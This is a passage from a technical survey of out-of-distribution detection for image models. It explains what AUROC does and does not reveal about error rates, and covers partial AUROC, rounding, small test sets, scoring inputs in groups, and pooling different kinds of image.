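Bhuyan then combined the encoders. For each encoder, the combined detector computes the share of ID images whose likelihood is no higher than the test image's, and it uses the smallest share as evidence of a shift. Its AUROC was at least 0.94 on all four test sets, which covered house numbers, new object classes, textures and corruptions. The detector suits a user who wants to catch any shift, but a user who cares only about content would get false alarms on corrupted images that DINOv2 alone would mostly avoid.

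Medical images show why people disagree about whether a detector should flag low-level changes. Wang and colleagues note that X-rays from different hospitals differ in low-level ways that can mislead a diagnostic model, so a detector should flag them. Li and colleagues also discuss images from other hospitals, but say that users may prefer a model that handles them correctly to one that only flags them. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on whether the diagnostic model works on the new hospital's images, which can't be determined from the label "ID" or "OOD".

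Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, make this dependence explicit by measuring only shifts that affect the deployed model. If f is the model's output, p the density of the training inputs and q the density of the test inputs, their measure is

S = −E_q[∇f(x) · ∇log(q(x)/p(x))]

where E_q is the average over test inputs. The first gradient is the direction in which the output is most sensitive, and the second is the direction in which inputs have become more common. If the two are perpendicular everywhere, S is zero however large the shift. For example, let f(x) = x₁ − x₂, and let p be a standard Gaussian. If we move the inputs by one unit along each axis, the output doesn't change and S = 0. If we move them by one unit along the first axis and by minus one along the second, the output rises by 2 and S = −2. A density score reacts equally to both shifts, because they have the same length.

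The test density q is unknown in practice, but the same quantity equals the test average of ∇²f + ∇log p · ∇f, where ∇²f is the sum of the second derivatives of f. Computing this average requires only the classifier and a generative model of the training data. However, where the classifier's confidence is close to 100%, its output is nearly flat and both terms are close to zero, so the measure could miss a photograph of a tulip that the classifier confidently labels as a bird.

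Some users need to know which kind of shift occurred. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a corrupted image may need to be discarded, while images of a new class may be worth adding to the training data. The paper tests detectors on CIFAR-10 against five kinds of OOD input: images with small adversarial changes, mirrored images, partly blacked-out images, butterflies and handwritten digits.

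A score based on the distance between a classifier's features and those of its training images had an average AUROC of 0.842. But a small network trained to identify the kind of input from this score was right only 50% of the time. The network reached 71% when given many measurements from a diffusion model, including pixel error, perceptual difference and texture, at several noise levels. The average AUROC of those measurements was slightly lower, at 0.826, so someone choosing by AUROC alone would pick the less informative detector. The choice of test data is also open to dispute, since many users would not want an alarm for a mirrored photograph of a truck.

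### Whether detectors answer the right question

Li and colleagues argue that existing methods do not measure how likely it is that an input came from a different distribution, which is what users want to know. Most of their experiments use classifiers. They trained one to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A score based on distance between features had an AUROC of 0.537, because the training task did not require features that separate dogs from cats. Scores based on the classifier's uncertainty have a different problem, since the classifier can be uncertain about an ambiguous image of a familiar kind and confident about an unfamiliar one.

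They extend the objection to generative models, which estimate the ID density but not the OOD density that the best possible score also needs. In their one-dimensional example, ID inputs come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD inputs from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the ID data has an AUROC of 0.855, because it assigns −2 and 2 the same likelihood even though OOD inputs cluster around 2. A model that wrongly places the ID mean at −2 has a higher AUROC of 0.921, which to three decimals is the highest that any score can reach.

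The example shows that a better model of the ID data can be a worse detector, but the wrong model does better only on this OOD set. If the OOD mean were −2 instead of 2, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.145, while the perfect model's would still be 0.855. A user who doesn't know where OOD inputs will fall is better off with the perfect model.

Li and colleagues found the same tension in real data. They fitted Gaussians to a classifier's features of ImageNet photographs and then made the fit steadily worse. Detection of images from classes outside ImageNet improved at every step. They also trained normalizing flows of different sizes on CelebA and tested them against CIFAR-10. As the flows assigned higher likelihoods to new faces, the AUROC first rose and then fell.

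A large diffusion model trained on ImageNet did reasonably well at detecting photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection, but failed badly on close-up photographs of textures. It often restored noisy texture images accurately, although it had not been trained on the texture dataset. These results cover only scoring by the diffusion model's training loss, so they don't show that detectors such as DUO, which use other measurements, must fail in the same way.

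The objection about the level of detail is harder to answer. Suppose the training images are half dogs and half cats, with 1,000 equally common dog breeds and 10 equally common cat breeds. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly makes any particular dog breed 100 times less likely than any particular cat breed. A score based on its likelihood would rate dogs as far more anomalous than cats, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect other species. That user needs a model of "dog" and "cat" that ignores breed, but a user looking for new breeds needs the detail. Both users have the same training images, so the images can't determine which level of detail is right.

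Li and colleagues therefore conclude that the user defines what counts as OOD, and in a benchmark the labels of the test images fix that definition. For a wildlife camera, a useful test set would include new species at existing sites and familiar species at new sites. The familiar species at new sites count as ID if the user wants alerts only for new species, but as OOD if the user wants alerts for anything that might confuse the classifier.

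## Computing AUROC and translating it into errors

DUO's AUROC of 0.876 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 doesn't directly show what share of OOD inputs the detector catches at a given false alarm rate. Converting AUROC into error rates requires an assumption about the shapes of the two score distributions, because very different shapes can produce the same AUROC.

### Why the area is a probability

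In the eight-score example, four columns under the ROC curve added up to the share of correctly ranked pairs. The same argument works for continuous distributions. If TPR(u) is the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of u, then

AUROC = ∫₀¹ TPR(u) du

To get a false-positive rate of u, we set the threshold so that a fraction u of ID scores lie above it. If we pick u uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the threshold has the same distribution as the score of a random ID input. TPR(u) is the probability that a random OOD input scores above that threshold. Averaging TPR(u) over u therefore gives the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input.

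*On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) derives the same result from TPR(u) = 1 − F_ood(F_id⁻¹(1 − u)), where F_ood and F_id are the fractions of OOD and ID scores at or below a given value.

*Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review of medical tests, describes the area under the ROC curve as the mean true-positive rate over all false-positive rates, weighted equally. If a user can accept false alarms on at most 1% of ID inputs, only 1% of the weight falls on usable thresholds, and half falls on thresholds that flag more than half of all ID inputs.

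### Order without distance

Applying a strictly increasing function g to every score does not change AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and g(a) > g(b) exactly when a > b. The ROC curve also stays the same, a property that *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* takes from a textbook by Pepe.

AUROC depends only on how a detector's scores rank the inputs, so researchers can compare generative models without putting their scores on a common scale. Negative log-likelihood and bits per dimension give the same AUROC for images of the same size, as do a raw reconstruction error and its Z-score.

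AUROC ignores how far apart the scores are. In the eight-score example, changing the highest OOD score from 8 to 8,000 leaves the AUROC at 0.875. Squeezing all eight scores into the range from 0.500 to 0.501 also leaves it unchanged, as long as their order stays the same.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues illustrated the problem with simulated detectors. One had an AUROC above 0.95, but a threshold set slightly too low would flag many ID inputs, and a slightly higher threshold would miss many OOD inputs. Another had the same AUROC to four decimal places, but its threshold could vary much more without causing many errors.

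A gap between scores is useful only if it is large compared with how much scores will shift, on the same scale, once the detector is in use. The size of the gap is not meaningful by itself, because an increasing transformation of the scores can widen or narrow it.

The gap between the ID and OOD histograms can also grow during training without any change in AUROC. In *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, Montazeran and Köthe (2025) trained Glow on small ImageNet photographs and scored groups of five images by how large a gradient each group produced in each layer of the model. The gap widened between 10 and 250 passes through the training data, but the AUROC was already at its maximum of 1.0000 after 10.

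The invariance holds only if the same transformation applies to every input. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) gives an example in which an object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and measures how far each box's contents are from the training data. The distances are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and these means:

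| Box size | Mean distance, ID | Mean distance, OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 12 |
| Large | 0 | 2 |

For boxes of the same size, the AUROC is 0.92. If we pool equal numbers of small and large boxes, it falls to 0.71, because small ID boxes almost always have larger distances than large OOD boxes. A single threshold that flags 5% of all ID boxes catches 76% of the small OOD boxes and none of the large ones. Separate thresholds for each size, each flagging 5% of the ID boxes of that size, catch 64% of the OOD boxes of each size.

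Subtracting 10 from the small boxes' distances would solve the problem. This preserves the ranking within each size but changes the ranking between sizes, so it changes the pooled AUROC. The complexity correction for likelihoods works similarly, by subtracting a different amount for each image.

### Normal scores with equal spread

If ID and OOD scores both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, every error rate is determined by one number, d, the distance between the two means in standard deviations. We can rescale the scores so that ID scores have mean 0, OOD scores have mean d, and both have standard deviation 1. We write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

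**AUROC.** If we subtract a random ID score from a random OOD score, the difference is normal with mean d. The variances add, so its standard deviation is √2. The OOD input wins when the difference is positive, which gives

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

**Overlap.** The two bell curves cross halfway between the means, at d/2. To the left of that point the OOD curve is lower, and to the right the ID curve is lower. The area under both curves therefore consists of the OOD scores below d/2 and the ID scores above it, each with probability Φ(−d/2):

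overlap = 2Φ(−d/2)

At a threshold of d/2, the two parts are also the share of OOD inputs missed and the share of ID inputs flagged. The overlap is the smallest possible sum of these two error rates. It equals 1 minus the largest vertical distance between the ROC curve and the diagonal, which *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* calls the Youden index.

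**True-positive rate.** To get a chosen false-positive rate, we put the threshold at z, the value that a standard normal number exceeds with that probability. For a false-positive rate of 1%, z is 2.33. The mean of the OOD scores is d − z above the threshold, so

TPR = Φ(d − z)

The table applies the three formulas to AUROCs that many papers would present as good results:

| AUROC | d | Overlap | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
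|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 36% | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 24% | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 10% | 95% | 83% | 58% |

Suppose a wildlife camera takes 10,000 photographs of familiar species a day. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 1% raises 100 false alarms a day and misses half of the photographs of new species. Reducing the false alarms to 10 a day increases the share it misses to 78%. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 would miss 42% if limited to 10 false alarms a day.

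An AUROC of 0.90 is "excellent" on the scale Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed, but here a detector with that AUROC catches fewer than a third of OOD inputs at a false-positive rate of 1%. DUO's AUROC of 0.876 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 would correspond to catching 24% of OOD inputs at the same false-positive rate.

### How well the formulas fit real detectors

The AUROC and TPR formulas can hold even when the raw histograms look very different from bell curves. An increasing transformation of the scores leaves the ROC curve unchanged, so the formulas hold whenever some such transformation would make both distributions normal with equal spread.

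Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured how many OOD images two classifier-based detectors, ODIN and SNGP, missed when the threshold flagged 5% of CIFAR-10 test images. The table compares the measured miss rates with those that the normal formulas predict from the published AUROCs.

| Detector | OOD data | AUROC | Predicted miss rate | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | TinyImageNet | 0.991 | 4.4% | 4.3% |
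| ODIN | LSUN (scenes) | 0.979 | 11.0% | 11.4% |
| ODIN | SVHN | 0.899 | 43.7% | 50.9% |
| SNGP | TinyImageNet | 0.974 | 13.6% | 14.1% |
| SNGP | LSUN (scenes) | 0.991 | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| SNGP | SVHN | 0.991 | 4.7% | 5.0% |

Five of the six predictions are within 0.6 percentage points of the measured values, even though SNGP's scores for ID images are bunched near zero. The sixth is too optimistic by 7 points. These results are encouraging, but testing at a false-positive rate of 5% doesn't cover the far tail, where a user with a limit of 0.1% would have to set the threshold.

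For diffusion models, Javid and colleagues compared Φ(d/√2) with measured AUROCs on 14 dataset pairs, using scores that combined reconstruction error and sensitivity in different proportions. They measured d in standard deviations of the ID scores. The average error was about 0.037. With normal scores of equal spread, lowering the AUROC by that amount, from 0.95 to 0.913, reduces the true-positive rate at 1% false positives from 50% to 34%.

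One likely source of error is that ID and OOD scores have different spreads. The *binormal model*, which *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* uses for medical tests, allows for this by giving each group its own standard deviation. If A is the distance between the means divided by the OOD standard deviation, and B is the ID standard deviation divided by the OOD one, then

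AUROC = Φ(A/√(1 + B²)) and TPR = Φ(A − Bz)

At a fixed AUROC of 0.95, the true-positive rate at 1% false positives depends on the relative spread of the OOD and ID scores. It is 75% if the OOD scores have twice the standard deviation of the ID scores, and 16% if they have half.

### Two detectors with an AUROC of 0.95

Two simple detectors show how much more the true-positive rate can vary.

The ID-tail detector scores 5% of ID inputs above every OOD input and the other 95% below every OOD input. The OOD input therefore has the higher score in 95% of ID-OOD pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.95. But any threshold low enough to flag an OOD input also flags that 5% of ID inputs. The detector therefore catches no OOD inputs at false-positive rates below 5%, but catches all of them just above 5%.

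The OOD-tail detector scores 5% of OOD inputs below every ID input and the other 95% above every ID input. Its AUROC is also 0.95. It catches 95% of OOD inputs with no false alarms, but catching any of the rest requires flagging every ID input.

The OOD-tail detector is better for a user who can accept 1% false alarms and wants to catch most OOD inputs, but the other detector is better if the user must catch every OOD input and can tolerate slightly more than 5% false alarms.

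These detectors are close to the worst and best that an AUROC of 0.95 allows at low false-positive rates. Let A now stand for any AUROC and α for the chosen false-positive rate. The ROC curve never falls, so to the right of α it is at least as high as TPR(α), and the area is at least (1 − α) · TPR(α). To the left of α, the curve is no higher than TPR(α), and to the right it is no higher than 1, so the area is at most α · TPR(α) + 1 − α. Rearranging gives

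1 − (1 − A)/α ≤ TPR(α) ≤ A/(1 − α)

Negative lower limits count as 0, and upper limits above 1 count as 1. With an AUROC of 0.95, the true-positive rate at 1% false positives can be anywhere from 0 to 96%. An AUROC of 0.99 guarantees a true-positive rate of at least 80% at 5% false positives, but the lower limit falls to 0 at 1% false positives.

### Tails in likelihood and reconstruction scores

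Real detectors can resemble either extreme. An ID tail arises when some familiar inputs are much harder to model than others. *ARES* (2022) found that, in real datasets, the distribution of normal inputs' reconstruction errors varies with where the inputs fall in the autoencoder's code space. A normal input from a difficult region can therefore have a large error. To account for this, the method compares each input's error with the errors of its nearest neighbours in code space. This moves scores by different amounts, so it can change their order.

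Combining several measurements can also produce an ID tail. Montazeran and Köthe took the logarithm of the gradient's size in each layer, which is roughly normally distributed for ID images, and added up the squared deviations from the ID averages. The sums were skewed to the right, which they attribute to strong correlation between neighbouring layers. If the layers were independent, large deviations in some would tend to offset small ones in others, and a sum over many layers would be close to normal.

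In the extreme case where all layers vary together, the sum behaves like the square of one normal variable. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector then flags an OOD input only if it scores more than 4.0 standard deviations above the ID mean, compared with 2.3 for a normally distributed score.

Generative models can assign higher likelihoods to some OOD inputs than to in-distribution ones, and a high AUROC can hide these failures. Suppose we use the likelihoods from a model trained on CIFAR-10 to detect OOD images, and the OOD test set contains 9,500 images of random noise and 500 of a single flat colour. The model gives noise a very low likelihood and flat colours a very high one, so the AUROC should be close to 0.95. The detector would still miss nearly all the flat images at any useful threshold.

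Autoencoders can have an OOD tail too, because they reconstruct some unfamiliar inputs well. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) describes a region outside the training data where anomalies get the same low scores as familiar inputs. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) reports such reconstructions on real data and recommends checking for them before relying on a detector in a safety-critical setting.

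Measured overlaps also show that AUROC does not determine shape. Montazeran and Köthe trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and compared its likelihoods for CIFAR-10 images with those for photographs of traffic signs:

| Training | AUROC | Measured overlap | Overlap if scores were normal with equal spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 passes through the data | 0.631 | 0.836 | 0.813 |
| Complete | 0.550 | 0.864 | 0.929 |

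The AUROC fell by 0.08, while the overlap rose by only 0.03. After complete training, the two distributions overlapped less than normal curves with the same AUROC would. This can happen when one distribution is wider than the other, even though neither group tends to score higher. A one-sided threshold separates such groups poorly.

### What AUROC is good for

Despite these problems, AUROC can still serve as a first comparison, because ranking detectors at a single false-positive rate could give different results depending on the rate chosen. The tutorial *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) notes that two classifiers can have the same AUROC even though one is better at the threshold that matters. It recommends comparing full ROC curves where possible, but accepts AUROC as a standard proxy because comparing many curves is cumbersome.

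When one detector's ROC curve is above another's everywhere, AUROC ranks the two correctly for every user, so its ranking can mislead only when the curves cross. The curves don't cross if both detectors' scores are normal with equal spread, because a larger d raises the true-positive rate at every false-positive rate. They also don't cross if one detector uses the best possible score, p_ood(x)/p_id(x).

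A low AUROC is stronger evidence than a high one because it limits how many OOD inputs any threshold can catch at a low false positive rate. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, the likelihood score of an autoregressive model had an AUROC of 0.16. By the upper limit above, no threshold on this score can catch more than about 16% of the SVHN images at 1% false positives, whatever the shape of the distributions. This rules out the one-sided score but not the model, since the two-sided test on the same likelihoods reached an AUROC of 0.69.

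An AUROC near 0.5 is less conclusive, because a detector with that score can still catch about 50% of out-of-distribution inputs at a 1% false-positive rate. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in reinforcement learning, includes a detector called CUSUM with an AUROC of 0.495, slightly below chance. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to the highest scores, was 0.556, against about 0.5 for chance. A second detector had a higher AUROC, 0.539, but a lower area under the precision-recall curve, 0.530. CUSUM's highest scores may therefore contain some useful information, although both detectors are weak.

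### Partial AUROC

The simplest remedy is to average the true-positive rate only over false-positive rates that a user might accept. *Partial AUROC* does this for the range from 0 to some limit p:

pAUROC(p) = (1/p) ∫₀ᵖ TPR(u) du

The partial AUROC is also the probability that a random OOD input outscores an ID input drawn at random from the share p of ID inputs with the highest scores. In the eight-score example, p = 0.25 leaves only the ID input that scores 6. Two of the four OOD inputs outscore it, so the partial AUROC is 0.5, compared with a full AUROC of 0.875.

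The DCASE challenge, a competition to detect faulty machines by sound, has used this measure for years. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2021 Challenge Task 2* (2021) explains that the challenge uses it because users cannot trust a system that often raises false alarms. According to *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (2026), the organisers still set p to 0.1 and combine partial and full AUROCs in a harmonic mean, which a single low value pulls down sharply.

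Another competition, the *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (2026), scores OOD detection in cosmological data by averaging the true-positive rate at 100 false-positive rates between 0.1% and 5%, instead of using the full AUROC. Scientists commonly use this range for statistical significance. The rates are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so about 59% of them are below 1%.

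Both measures separate detectors that have the same full AUROC of 0.95:

| Detector | TPR at 1% FPR | Partial AUROC, p = 0.1 | Mean TPR, 0.1% to 5% FPR, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID-tail detector | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Normal scores, equal spread | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| OOD-tail detector | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The main drawback of partial AUROC is that someone has to choose the range. In the first row, the ID-tail detector's partial AUROC is 0 with p = 0.05, 0.5 with p = 0.1 and 0.75 with p = 0.2. A researcher who chooses p after seeing the results can make the same detector look useless or fairly good.

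Partial AUROC also depends on which class is positive. If we treat ID as positive and reverse the sign of the scores, the full AUROC stays at 0.95, but the partial AUROCs of the two tail detectors at p = 0.1 swap. Papers therefore have to state the positive class as well as p.

The chance level also changes. A detector that guesses at random has a partial AUROC of p/2, or 0.05 for p = 0.1. Some software, including scikit-learn, rescales partial AUROC so that chance is 0.5. A mean true-positive rate of 0.50 over this range then becomes 0.74, which is easy to mistake for a much better result.

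Partial AUROC uses only the highest-scoring ID inputs, so it needs a larger test set than full AUROC. The DUO benchmark has 500 ID images per pair, so a partial AUROC would depend on 50 ID images for p = 0.1 and five for p = 0.01. Five hundred images are too few to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would correspond to half an image.

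## When a perfect AUROC goes with overlapping scores

An AUROC of exactly 100% means that every OOD score in the test exceeds every ID score, so the two sets of scores cannot overlap. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues cite a method that reached 100% on SVHN with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as ID. They point out that a perfect AUROC means only that at least one threshold makes no errors on the test data.

Scores that don't overlap don't guarantee a perfect AUROC. If ID scores lie between 4 and 5, while half the OOD scores lie between 1 and 2 and half between 7 and 8, the two sets don't overlap, but the AUROC is 0.5.

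A paper can report an AUROC of 1.0 even when the scores overlap. The true value may be slightly lower, the test set may be too small to reveal the overlap, or the AUROC may have been computed from different scores than the ones that overlap.

### Rounding

Most papers print AUROC to three decimals, so "1.000" covers everything from 0.9995 upwards. If ID and OOD scores are normal with equal spread, the formulas from the previous section give the overlap that the rounding can hide:

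| Printed AUROC | Lowest value it covers | Overlap | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.995 | 6.9% | 71% |
| 1.000 | 0.9995 | 2.0% | 94% |
| 1.0000 | 0.99995 | 0.6% | 99% |

In the middle row, a threshold halfway between the means flags 1% of ID inputs and misses 1% of OOD inputs.

Score distributions with other shapes allow a little more overlap. Suppose 3.2% of OOD scores are distributed exactly like the highest 3.2% of ID scores, and all other OOD scores are higher than any ID score. An OOD input can score below an ID input only when both scores are in the shared range, and then only half the time, so this happens in ½ × 0.032², or about 0.05%, of pairs. The AUROC is again 0.9995, with an overlap of 3.2%. No larger overlap is possible at this AUROC, because an overlap of o keeps the ROC curve from rising more than 1 − o above the diagonal, which limits the area under it to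 at most 1 − o²/2.

Each of DUO's AUROCs of 1.000 with CelebA as ID comes from 500 ID and 500 OOD images, which form 250,000 ID-OOD pairs. Up to 125 of those pairs could be in the wrong order and the AUROC would still round to 1.000.

### Small samples

Even an AUROC of exactly 1 describes only the inputs in the test. If we set the threshold at the highest of n ID scores, the detector flags none of those n inputs. But a new input from the same distribution is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it exceeds the threshold with probability 1/(n + 1), which is the expected false-positive rate on new ID data.

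A threshold at the highest of 500 ID scores gives an average false alarm rate of about 0.2%, or 20 false alarms a day for a wildlife camera that takes 10,000 photographs of familiar species daily. The rate in a particular case could easily be higher. If it were 0.6%, there would still be a 5% chance that none of the 500 test images exceeded the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces this risk but brings the threshold closer to the OOD scores. Similarly, a threshold at the lowest of m OOD scores misses 1/(m + 1) of new OOD inputs on average.

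Small tests can also miss a rare kind of failure. Suppose a detector scores 1% of OOD inputs below every ID input and the rest above every ID input, so that its true AUROC is 0.99. A test with 50 OOD inputs has a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of including none of that 1%, in which case the measured AUROC is exactly 1. With 500 OOD inputs, the chance falls to 0.7%.

The usual confidence intervals don't show the uncertainty in a perfect AUROC. Kolev, Naskinova and colleagues (2026), in *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show*, tested a blood-based score for sepsis on 28 patients and 25 healthy people and got an AUROC of exactly 1. The standard formula then gives a variance of zero, and resampling the same people always gives an AUROC of 1. Kolev and colleagues reject treating the 28 × 25 = 700 pairs of a patient and a healthy person as independent trials, because the pairs involve only 53 people. Doing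 so would give an interval from 0.995 to 1.000.

They report a lower bound of 0.887 instead, based on 25 pairs that use no one twice. If the true AUROC were A, all 25 independent comparisons would be correct with probability A²⁵, which is 5% when A is 0.887. The same calculation for 500 ID and 500 OOD images gives a lower bound of 0.994. If the ID and OOD scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.994 means the two distributions overlap by 7.6%.

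The perfect score also depended on an easy comparison. When Kolev and colleagues replaced the healthy people with uninfected intensive-care patients and repeated their procedure, the AUROC was 0.730. In the original comparison, 12.5% of scores built from ten random genes did as well as the score built from the ten selected genes.

### Groups of inputs

A detector can classify a group of inputs more reliably than a single input. Suppose ID and OOD scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and their means are one standard deviation apart. If the detector averages the scores of M independent inputs that are either all ID or all OOD, the distance between the means stays the same but the standard deviation is divided by √M. The separation d, measured in standard deviations, therefore grows from 1 to √M.

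| Inputs per group | Separation d | Overlap of group scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 62% | 0.7602 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 26% | 0.9431 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 11% | 0.9873 |
| 25 | 5.00 | 1% | 0.9998 |

A paper could therefore show a histogram in which single-image scores overlap by 62% and correctly report an AUROC of 1.000 for groups of 25 images. Montazeran and Köthe used groups of five when they reported an AUROC of 1.0000 for small ImageNet photographs.

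Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, designed their test for groups. It applies the two-sided likelihood test to the average over the group. To set the threshold, they drew many groups at random from held-out ID images and chose the value that 99% of those groups stayed below. The table shows the share of groups that the test flagged, using Glow models:

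| ID data | Groups drawn from | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (false alarms) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The result in the second row depends heavily on group size. A user who sees pairs of images would miss more than half of the SVHN pairs, while a user who sees ten at a time would miss almost none.

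Averaging over a group helps only if the mean likelihoods of ID and OOD images differ. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the test flagged only about 20% of groups, even with 150 images per group. With CelebA as ID, the likelihoods of new faces and CIFAR photographs peaked at nearly the same value. Larger groups could not help there, because the average over the whole CIFAR test set was closer to the training average than the average for new faces was. Results also depended on the model. With clothing as ID and images of letters (NotMNIST) as OOD, the test flagged 99% of pairs when it used a VAE. With PixelCNN, it flagged only 1% of groups at every group size tested.

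Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, reported AUROCs for single images and for groups of five side by side. They compared the typicality test with their own method, which uses gradient sizes as Montazeran and Köthe's does. The results below are for Glow:

| ID data | OOD data | Typicality, 1 image | Typicality, 5 images | Gradients, 1 image | Gradients, 5 images |
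|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.8599 | 0.9961 | 0.8747 | 0.9989 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.3680 | 0.4737 | 0.5155 | 0.9525 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.9829 | 1.0000 | 0.9658 | 0.9992 |
| Traffic signs | SVHN | 0.3469 | 0.6119 | 0.9858 | 1.0000 |
| Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | 0.6423 | 0.9613 | 0.9126 | 1.0000 |

They tested each method on 20 combinations of ID and OOD data. Of the resulting 40 AUROCs, only one was printed as 1.0000 for single images, compared with eight for groups of five.

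Scoring inputs in groups can even move an AUROC from one side of 0.5 to the other, as it did for the typicality test with traffic signs as ID and SVHN house numbers as OOD. This is probably because the likelihoods of single traffic signs vary widely above and below their average. These deviations partly cancel within a group, while the house numbers' smaller but more consistent offset from that average remains.

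In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) consider it unrealistic for most applications to assume that inputs arrive in groups that are all ID or all OOD. Zhang and colleagues add that a detector that screens inputs for a classifier has to judge each one separately.

If this assumption fails and only one of the 25 inputs in the earlier example is OOD, the group's average shifts by just 1/25 of a standard deviation of the single scores, and the AUROC for telling such groups from pure ID groups is 0.56. Scoring that input alone would have given 0.76. The inputs must also be independent, and consecutive frames from one camera are not. A correlation of only 0.1 between the scores within each group lowers the AUROC for groups of 25 from 0.9998 to 0.972.

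The score given to a single image can also depend on the other images in its batch. Many networks use batch normalization, which rescales the activations inside the network by their mean and variance. During training, the network computes these from the current batch of images, and afterwards it normally uses stored averages. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (Song, Song and Ermon, 2019) instead uses the current batch's statistics to detect OOD images. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that this sharply lowers the likelihoods of OOD images but hardly changes those of ID images. An AUROC measured on batches of purely OOD images therefore doesn't apply to a single OOD image among familiar ones.

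### Pooling different kinds of image

Pooling small and large boxes lowered the AUROC in an earlier example, and the same can happen to a detector that is perfect within each kind of image. Suppose that a test contains equal numbers of simple and complex images, with these scores:

| Kind of image | ID scores | OOD scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1–2 | 3–4 | 1.00 |
| Complex | 5–6 | 7–8 | 1.00 |
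| Both together | 1–2 and 5–6 | 3–4 and 7–8 | 0.75 |

In the pooled data, the simple OOD images score below the complex ID images, so the detector ranks every pair of these images in the wrong order. Such pairs make up a quarter of all ID-OOD pairs. A threshold of 2.5 catches all OOD images but flags half of the ID images. Raising the threshold to 6.5 removes the false alarms but misses half of the OOD images.

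In this example, the pooled ID and OOD scores interleave but don't overlap. If all complex images scored 2 points lower, their ID scores would fall between 3 and 4, the same range as the simple OOD scores. With scores spread evenly over each range, the pooled distributions would overlap by 50%, although the AUROC within each kind of image would still be 1. The pooled AUROC would rise to 0.875, because the detector would correctly rank half of the pairs it previously ranked incorrectly.

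Scores that track image complexity, such as negative log-likelihood, are prone to this problem. Dauncey and colleagues found that the choice of training data had surprisingly little effect on how Glow and diffusion models ranked whole datasets by likelihood. If a wildlife camera takes smooth, dark photographs at night and photographs full of foliage by day, a night photograph of a new species could easily score lower than a day photograph of a familiar one.

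Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, give the general formula for a score that is perfect within each kind but otherwise ranks inputs by kind. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the shares of the kinds, with OOD inputs equally common in each. A random OOD input and a random ID input are of the same kind with probability Σqₖ², and then the OOD input wins. When the kinds differ, it wins half the time. The pooled AUROC is therefore

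AUROC = ½ + ½ Σqₖ²

which is 0.75 for two equally common kinds and 0.55 for ten.

Pooling can also make the weaker of two detectors look better. A detector with an AUROC of 0.80 within each kind, and the same score distributions for both kinds, has a pooled AUROC of 0.80, which is higher than that of the perfect detector in the table. Movahhedrad and colleagues found such reversals when they compared 35 ways of estimating a language model's uncertainty on four question-answering tasks. In 66 comparisons, one method had the higher AUROC on every task, but the other had the higher AUROC on some mixture of the tasks. Aligning each method's score distributions across the tasks removed all 66 reversals.

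The same problem arises when researchers pool scores from separately trained models. Kolev and colleagues split sepsis patients and uninfected intensive-care patients into five parts and scored each part with its own model. The AUROC averaged 0.730 within the parts, but pooling the raw scores lowered it to 0.632 because scores from different models weren't comparable. When they replaced each score with its rank within its own part, the pooled AUROC returned to 0.730.

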